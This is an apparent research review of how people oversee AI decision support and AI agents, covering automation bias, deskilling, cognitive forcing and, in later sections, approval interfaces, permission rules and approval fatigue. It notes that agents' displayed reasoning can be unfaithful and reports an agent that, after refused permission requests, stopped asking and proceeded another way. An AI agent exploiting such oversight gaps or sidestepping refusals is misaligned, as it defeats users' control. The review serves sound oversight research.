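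GPT-3.5's mistakes did follow teachable patterns, but the program used in the original lessons described such patterns less accurately than a language model that was given a list of the mistakes. Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the accuracy of people's answers was the wrong measure, because people can know that the AI is likely to fail on a question and still not know the answer. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, gave them the original lessons, and then asked about the same questions again. Eighteen people got better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average effect was large (0.88 standard deviations).

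This is encouraging but weak evidence that lessons can improve epistemic access even when they do not improve decisions. The experiment had no comparison group, and people may have improved because they saw the questions twice. The lessons also misled people on some subjects. Correct predictions of the AI's failures fell from 64 to 12 per cent on questions about moral scenarios, and from 50 to 8 per cent on questions about machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to questions that the descriptions did not fit.

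Trainers can also deliberately expose operators to system failures. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not remove the risk of following false advice. A bank could do the same by including files with planted errors in its training exercises. The officer would learn that the model can fail, but she would learn where it fails only if the planted errors resembled real ones.

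### When the operator's picture is wrong

All of this support depends on new cases resembling the past cases on which the bank measured the model's performance. If a recession begins, applicants with the same income and debts may default more often than before, so calibrated scores become overconfident and conformal sets lose their guarantee. The officer may not notice. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, most participants did not report that the AI had become less reliable.

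Errors may also be too irregular to learn. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) notes that current AI systems can fail on tasks people find easy and succeed on tasks they find hard, and that seeing a system perform one task often does not help people predict how it will do on another. Better models may have fewer error patterns to teach operators. On one set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five teachable groups that covered 38 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors, but only one for the more capable GPT-4o, covering 11 per cent of its errors. The remaining errors could follow patterns that the problem categories did not capture.

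An operator who has learned a system's weaknesses can also be caught out by an update. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same researchers who invented Marvin had people play 150 rounds and raised his accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent halfway through. Players did better if the new Marvin made no new kinds of mistake. If he did, they earned less than players whose Marvin had not improved at all, because they kept trusting him where he had become unreliable. Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

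Compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

If the old credit model is right on 800 files and the new one is right on 850 but gets 60 of the original 800 wrong, the compatibility score is 740/800, or 0.925. Bansal and colleagues simulated an update by training a credit model on 200 examples and then a better one on 5,000. The compatibility score was only 0.66, so the better model was wrong on about a third of the cases that the old one had got right. Most banks start with far more than 200 examples, so their updates are probably less disruptive. Developers can penalise new errors during training. In these tests, doing so could make a model somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy substantially. Without a compatible update, the bank has to retrain its officers before they start using the new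 version.

### Limits compared with reasons

Knowing where the model fails helps the loan officer understand things that an explanation of one output leaves out, such as the system's state and the likely risks. It also helps her decide which files deserve her time. The evidence that it improves decisions is promising but limited. The traffic-light lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, whereas the average benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis was equivalent to about one point. But the lessons did not help on exam questions, and a single success is not comparable with an average of many studies. The closest thing to a direct comparison is Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle experiment. People who saw the AI's probabilities corrected more of its errors than people who saw written explanations, but the difference could have been due to chance.

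An operator cannot tell from a failure rate whether a particular recommendation is wrong. If the model is right about 90 per cent of similar applicants, the officer still needs facts about this applicant to find out whether he belongs to the other 10 per cent. The model may also assign high confidence to its recommendation about the applicant with the clerical error, because his file looks like that of any borrower who has paid late twice.

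## How support changes the operator's own judgement

Decision support can change how closely the loan officer checks a file and how sure she feels, and over the years it may change how well she judges files by herself. She could still catch the clerical error, because she knows from years of lending that other banks' records contain mistakes, and she could confirm this one with a phone call. But she will only call if she still has some doubt after reading the recommendation.

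A recommendation can have these effects with or without reasons. Most research on changes in judgement compares people who receive advice with people who work alone, so it measures the effect of recommendations in general rather than of explanations.

### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment on automation bias that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

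| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital could not tell from its ordinary results which radiologists would catch an error. The table does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because it compares them with correct suggestions rather than with radiologists reading alone. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60 per cent of the 12 difficult mammograms correctly without help, the wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 percentage points rather than 60. Sánchez also points out that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings.

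A smaller eye-tracking study does have an unaided baseline. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The researchers had included many AI errors in the test, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic. It is hard to see how a local explanation would have helped readers find these cancers, because the AI had made no mark to explain.

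Trainees may be especially vulnerable to a tool's errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians children's records to assess for autism, some of them with a tool that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. Trainees were right 69 per cent of the time when the tool was right and never when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right 56 per cent of the time when the tool was right and 67 per cent when it was wrong. The other results imply that trainees made only four decisions when the tool was wrong, so this is weak evidence. Confidence was high whether or not the tool was right.

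Some of this has little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI or, supposedly, from a human expert.

### Anchoring and narrowed search

Advice can also influence people who do not accept it. In anchoring, a person starts from a suggested answer and adjusts it, often too little. A loan officer who thinks the model's limit of 10,000 is too low might offer 12,000, even though she would have offered 20,000 without seeing the model's figure.

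Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, looked for such effects among 228 American critical care physicians. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may need fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors), or both. The physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments for each of six complex cases, with most of the treatments arranged in a grid of fluid and vasopressor options. Five experts had rated every treatment beforehand. An analysis of 6,928 earlier patients suggested that the AI's recommendations were better overall than what doctors had done, but that this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

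Each physician saw one form of advice, and decided one case without any.

| Advice | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did not do significantly better or worse with any form of advice than with none, although they did significantly better with a single recommendation than when told which options to avoid. The recommendation still raised the share choosing the recommended treatment from 8.0 to 26.8 per cent, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

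The recommendation also affected decisions that did not match it exactly. When it was poor, 38.8 per cent of decisions were for a treatment one step from the recommended one on the grid, compared with 25.5 per cent without advice (not quite a significant difference). When it was good, the share fell from 48.7 per cent without advice to 21.3 per cent with it. Physicians tended to accept the recommended fluids and change the vasopressors. A hospital that counted only accepted and rejected recommendations would record these decisions as overrides and miss the recommendation's influence.

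Sivaraman and colleagues consider this influence mostly helpful. They suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the case, and seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder. But with only six cases, the benefit may depend on where the good treatments were on the grid. If the best treatment had been at the far end, a pull towards the recommendation would have done harm. A similar harm occurred when the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment. Physicians then chose that treatment 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent without advice.

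Offering more options did not make physicians search more widely either. Those who saw two or three options chose one of them 38.5 per cent of the time, up from 15.6 per cent, and showed no sign that they could tell good lists from poor ones. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study had a similar problem with lists of five diagnoses.

### Lost doubt

An operator who is unsure does not always have to decide. A loan officer, for example, can ask for more documents or refer the file to someone more senior, provided she notices that she does not know enough.

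*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether advice makes people less likely to decline to answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI on offer almost always got wrong.

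In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6 per cent. The second experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. The third compared people with and without money at stake:

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
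| No money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

In the fourth set-up, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does above many search results, and the share of declined questions fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Their data also fit a simpler account, in which the threshold stays the same and people believe the AI. In the second experiment, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents and declining cost nothing, so answering made sense for anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. With money at stake, people with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If that means roughly a 73 per cent chance of being right, they were correct to answer given what they believed, and nobody had told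 them that the AI was bad at these particular questions.

A bank would need to know which explanation is true to choose a remedy. If advice makes officers need more doubt before they refer a file, the bank could instruct them to refer more files. If officers are too confident in the model, they need to learn where it fails. Either way, a bank that relies on its officers to flag doubtful files should expect fewer flags once they see a recommendation.

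These experiments tested advice without explanations. Explanations may reduce doubt further, since the students in Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment became more confident only when they saw an explanation.

### Responsibility and the effect of explanations

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, separated explanations from advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone received an AI's advice, and about half also saw a SHAP explanation of it. They had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, each person changed about one right answer to a wrong one and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones.

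The researchers propose that an explanation makes an AI seem transparent, which helps people spot its mistakes but also leads them to see it as competent and responsible for the result, so they check less. At the bank, this would work against the explanation's purpose, which is to help the officer take responsibility for the decision. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived transparency had a direct effect of −0.26 on harmful changes of mind and an indirect effect of +0.43 through trust and responsibility, for a net effect of +0.17, meaning more harmful changes.

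The mechanism is plausible, but this experiment is only weak evidence that explanations caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, but transparency, trust and responsibility were ratings people gave after finishing with the cars. Someone who had often followed the AI might have called it competent and responsible to justify having done so. The random assignment gives a much weaker result. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful changes per person over twelve cars, which could easily be chance. The correlation between seeing explanations and holding the AI responsible (0.100) could also easily be chance.

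### Skill

People keep a skill by practising it, and operators get less practice when they rely on the system to look for them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported the best-known field evidence in 2025, from four endoscopy centres in Poland where doctors had begun to use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

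The study was not a randomised trial, and critics quickly found other possible explanations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several of their objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon. Adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, although one would expect them to if the doctors had lost skill.

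A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
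| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, only the inexperienced doctors improved significantly with AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained nothing from the AI, may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real loss, because its margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

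Laboratory experiments show declines much sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people did reading comprehension problems. After the AI was removed, those who had used it solved 76 per cent of the remaining problems and skipped more of them than people who had never had it, who solved 89 per cent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse after losing access to it, although they may already have been weaker. An effect that appears within a single session is more likely to come from missed practice or reduced effort than from the loss of an established skill. Practice without help can also raise accuracy, as it apparently did for the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study.

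### Deciding first, waiting and asking

Designers can try to protect the operator's judgement with cognitive forcing, which means making it harder to accept an output without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggestions. In one version of forcing, people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click to see it.

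| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | The same with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance. But when the AI was wrong, people were still right far less often than they would have been working alone. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also made less use of good advice. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people were right about 72 per cent of the time without forcing and 67 per cent with it. In signal detection terms, people became somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5) and less inclined to follow any suggestion (the criterion moved from about −0.5 to −0.2).

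Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong in half of all cases, they would be right 47 per cent of the time with forcing and 40 per cent without. With an AI that was wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, they would be right 65 per cent of the time with forcing and 69 per cent without. A bank with an accurate model would therefore lose accuracy by using forcing on every file, which would be worthwhile only if the errors it prevented were much more serious than the ones it caused.

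Forcing also takes time and annoys people. A 30-second wait on forty files adds 20 minutes to the officer's day. Participants rated the forced versions as more complex. The people who most liked and trusted the AI tended to do worst when it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions the most frustrating, which suggests that an office would be tempted to switch them off.

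Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, having people decide before they saw the model's prediction removed the harm caused by showing them its formula.

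*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), found no significant difference in diagnostic scores between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first and those who formed their own opinion first. The first group scored 9.9 points higher than clinicians using conventional resources, and the second scored 6.8 points higher. However, the AI was a chatbot customised for collaboration, which could combine both opinions and criticise them. The average scores also do not show whether clinicians who decided first were better at catching the AI's mistakes.

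### Accountability, training and job design

An organisation can also give operators a stronger reason to check the system's decisions. *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, describes flight simulations in which people were less prone to automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Two-person crews were as prone to it as individuals. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, financial incentives led people to ask the AI for advice less often and to get more answers right, but those people still did worse than people without AI.

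What operators have to justify strongly affects their judgement. If the bank asks the officer to justify every override but never asks why she accepted a recommendation, it gives her a reason to accept. Sánchez supports the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol's recommendation that clinicians record why they followed or rejected an AI's advice, and that they give a reason beyond the AI having advised it. Requiring reasons for both is fairer, but it adds paperwork to every case, and a busy officer may soon start entering a stock phrase.

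Warnings and training have a mixed record too. In one of the flight simulations, people did better after learning about automation bias and being told to verify the system's output. But in a 2026 trial, 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions in three of six cases. The course did not prevent this loss of accuracy, but it may have reduced it, which the trial could not test because it had no untrained group.

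An organisation can protect people's skills by showing them how they use the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most with an AI assistant that gave full answers on request. Some regularly saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The message roughly halved their odds of requesting a full answer and, in a later test without AI, raised their odds of solving a problem by about 50 per cent. Awarding points for using less help had no detectable effect. However, these people were there to learn, whereas a loan officer is there to get through her files. The bank could give her some files without a recommendation, which would keep her in practice and show how well she does alone. But if the model is more accurate than she is, some applicants would get worse decisions.

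The job itself also affects how well people keep paying attention. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's chats with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive, had little contact with the students, and could not see whether their feedback changed anything. In the final weeks, the researchers let them filter the chats and share interesting ones with each other. The tutors liked both features but still doubted that their work mattered, with some reason, since the course used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study did not measure whether better working conditions led tutors to catch more errors. The tutors' boredom resembles the approval fatigue of people who supervise AI agents.

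### Whether human review gives false assurance

If none of these measures is reliable, requiring a person to check an AI system could do more harm than good. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, argued this in 2022 after surveying policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, summarises Green's empirical conclusion that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require. They follow algorithms too much or too little, and they are poor judges of an algorithm's accuracy.

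Green's main worry is that requiring a person to have the final say makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency may adopt a tool it should have rejected, and the person who signed off takes the blame when it fails. He therefore wants the agency to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. Laux cites some evidence of this false assurance from a study in which people initially trusted an AI system more after hearing that a human was involved.

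The empirical conclusion is too sweeping, though. The sepsis physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56 per cent of cases, even though less than a third of the recommendations they received were optimal. This shows that people do not always follow bad advice, although these physicians were experts working on one difficult patient at a time, and an officer with forty files is in a very different situation.

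Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight suggest a reasonable reply to Green's pessimism. An organisation can influence each of them, so failures under bad conditions do not show that oversight would fail under good ones. The bank still needs Green's test, however, because it has to observe whether its officers catch errors.

Laux replies by distinguishing two kinds of overseer. First-degree overseers, like the loan officer, can influence a decision before the system's output is final. Second-degree overseers review decisions afterwards, for example by auditing the system's logs, and can correct them. Most experiments on automation bias involve first-degree overseers. Second-degree overseers can look at thousands of decisions together and see patterns that are invisible in a single file.

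Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis warning system made by the American company Epic before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw one alert at a time could not have noticed these error rates. The case supports Laux's distinction, but also Green's argument, because testing the system before it went into use could have found the same faults. Reviewing a system afterwards is also too late for some of the people affected, such as an applicant who has already lost the house he wanted to buy.

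Second-degree overseers can also lack competence or have the wrong incentives, so Laux proposes designing both roles on the expectation that people will sometimes fail. His six principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having several people decide together. Group decisions need care, because flight crews were no less prone to automation bias than individuals. In the Google DeepMind study, however, majority votes were more accurate than individual judgements. Several officers who judge a file separately may be a better safeguard than a committee looking at the same recommendation.

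Under a newer taxonomy by Kevin Baum and Laux, which Faas and colleagues use, a person who must approve every output is one more step in the process, and she provides no oversight if she approves as a matter of routine. An overseer needs judgement that is at least partly independent of the system, and she loses some of that independence when she relies on the system's own account of each case. On this view, an explanation could leave the loan officer better informed about the model but less able to check its decisions.

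The bank could test this by giving two groups of officers the same files, some with planted errors, and showing only one group the model's recommendation and reasons.

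## Support for people who supervise AI agents

So far, the loan officer has judged one recommendation at a time. An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as email, databases and web browsers. She might let an agent handle most of an application, including requesting missing documents, updating the file and drafting the decision letter. To oversee the agent, she has to know what it plans to do, what it has already done and how its actions combine, because a step that looks harmless by itself can be wrong given the steps before it.

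*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. Later, the agent asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved this auditor and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains data from the individual invoices. Nothing in the request shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

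Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise agents are usually also their users. An officer who uses an agent to work on an application wants it finished, and every minute she spends checking the work reduces the time the agent saves her.

### What the usual displays show

Most agents come with some of the following displays.

| Display | What the operator learns | What it leaves out |
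|---|---|---|
| Plan, shown before the work starts | The steps the agent intends to take | Whether it keeps to them, and decisions that come up on the way |
| Approval request | The next action, often as a computer command | What the action will affect, and the earlier steps that make it safe or unsafe |
| Log of actions | Each step in order, sometimes with screenshots | Which steps matter now, and what the agent failed to look for |
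| Summary | The result and the main steps | Small errors and assumptions |
| Displayed reasoning | The agent's stated reasons | Possibly the real reasons, since displayed reasoning can be unfaithful |

An approval request can be accurate and still leave the operator poorly informed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces, so a developer could review every line and still miss what the agent did.

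### Finding errors in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions, screenshots and summaries. Each study had twelve participants. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. On another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when there were only two.

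The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People recognised 39 per cent of the agent's wrong answers when given a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent when given a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent when given a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These differences are uncertain, because each person judged only two wrong answers with each type of summary, and each type was used with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart made that process easiest to see, which may be why people recognised the fewest wrong answers with it.

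The researchers then built a new interface around the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for a display that separates an agent's reasoning, actions, files and use of time. Eight people answered questions about two agents' work, using the new display for one and a standard dashboard for the other. With the new display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93 per cent right instead of 80. Without one participant who scored 50 per cent with the dashboard, the dashboard average would have been about 84 per cent.

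In the AgentGUI study, participants looked up facts, such as how long the agent had spent on a step, and the researchers told them where to look. Overseers also have to notice problems that nobody has asked them about. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* by giving 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced either correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

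### Approving one action at a time

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each use one of four interfaces to approve or refuse twelve requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log in time order.

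The fourth interface contained the same facts as the log but organised them around what the action would do. It put the user's instruction at the top and showed the relevant history next to the pending action. A sentence above the buttons connected the two, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The interface did not indicate whether this broke the instruction, so reviewers had to decide for themselves.

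| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | −0.19 |

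(The values of d′ and c are calculated from the approval rates. A negative c means that reviewers leaned towards approving.)

With more information, reviewers got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, but they also became less willing to approve any request. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Reorganising the facts may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, reviewers who saw the reorganised facts approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The differences in comprehension and in approvals of legitimate requests were also too uncertain to rule out no effect. When the danger depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

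Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work than in the study. Suppose 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and reviewers behaved the same way. With the short description, they would approve five or six of the 10 and refuse about 80 legitimate requests. With the reorganised display, they would approve two or three and refuse about 140. At the median review times, they would also spend about nine hours on the requests instead of four and a half. The extra time and refusals would be worth it for payments to strangers, but probably not for edits to a draft.

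The connecting sentences in this experiment were always correct. In a separate test, the software that would generate them missed 13 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confidently worded but wrong sentence could cause automation bias, and that they have not tested whether reviewers would notice one.

### Rules that users write in advance

A user can avoid some approval requests by setting rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

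One group decided on every action. In another, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | User decides every action | Model screens actions first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
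| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approved when shown an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules let the most overreach through, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and these individual approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Every action that read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for these actions would have blocked them all without stopping any useful work, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

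Selection could explain part of the difference in approval rates, since people who most disliked an action may have banned it, so they never saw the request. But selection cannot explain why more overreach went through in total. Yan's experiment does not show why people with rules approved more, though they may have felt that the rules already protected them. All three groups reported a high degree of control.

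Some of the approvals also may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action that the assigned task did not require as overreach. This included calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent of the people who decided every action allowed, and many of them may have found the call useful. The results for private messages are more worrying, because 74 per cent of the people asked under their own rules let the agent read them, compared with 35 per cent of those who decided every action.

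### How developers oversee agents

Software developers have the most experience working with agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, 12 from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code, and each correction could mean checking everything again.

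They coped by taking shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that its code was correct. They also skimmed its work for anything odd, and tended to trust it on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

These shortcuts save time and often work, but relying on tests fails when defective code passes the available checks, as it did in the situation Dissanayake and colleagues created. Developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects check its work least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One participant gave the same task to two agents and had more confidence when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake. The interviews took place in mid-2025 and mostly concerned small tasks, so they may understate how hard it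 is to follow an agent that works for hours.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners in mid-2026 and surveyed another 115. Among those who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About 42 per cent sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 58 per cent wanted permanent logs, which can help to establish later what went wrong even if nobody reads them during the work.

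In the same survey, 73 per cent of respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, while 63 per cent doubted that agents did what they claimed to be doing, so at least a third must have given both answers. One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals, and so did not know what refusing would achieve.

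### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Salerno and colleagues cite an approval rate of 93 per cent for Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97 per cent.

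Most of an AI agent's permission requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic tested their vigilance more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

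The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Those who had answered 50 requests may also have been faster clickers from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Anthropic was also using the test to support replacing most requests in its product with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many safe ones the testers or the automatic check would have blocked. Even so, 13.6 per cent is very low. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests with the simplest display, perhaps because half the requests they saw were unsafe and they had learned to expect them.

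Many users avoid approval requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not given enough information (some involved both).

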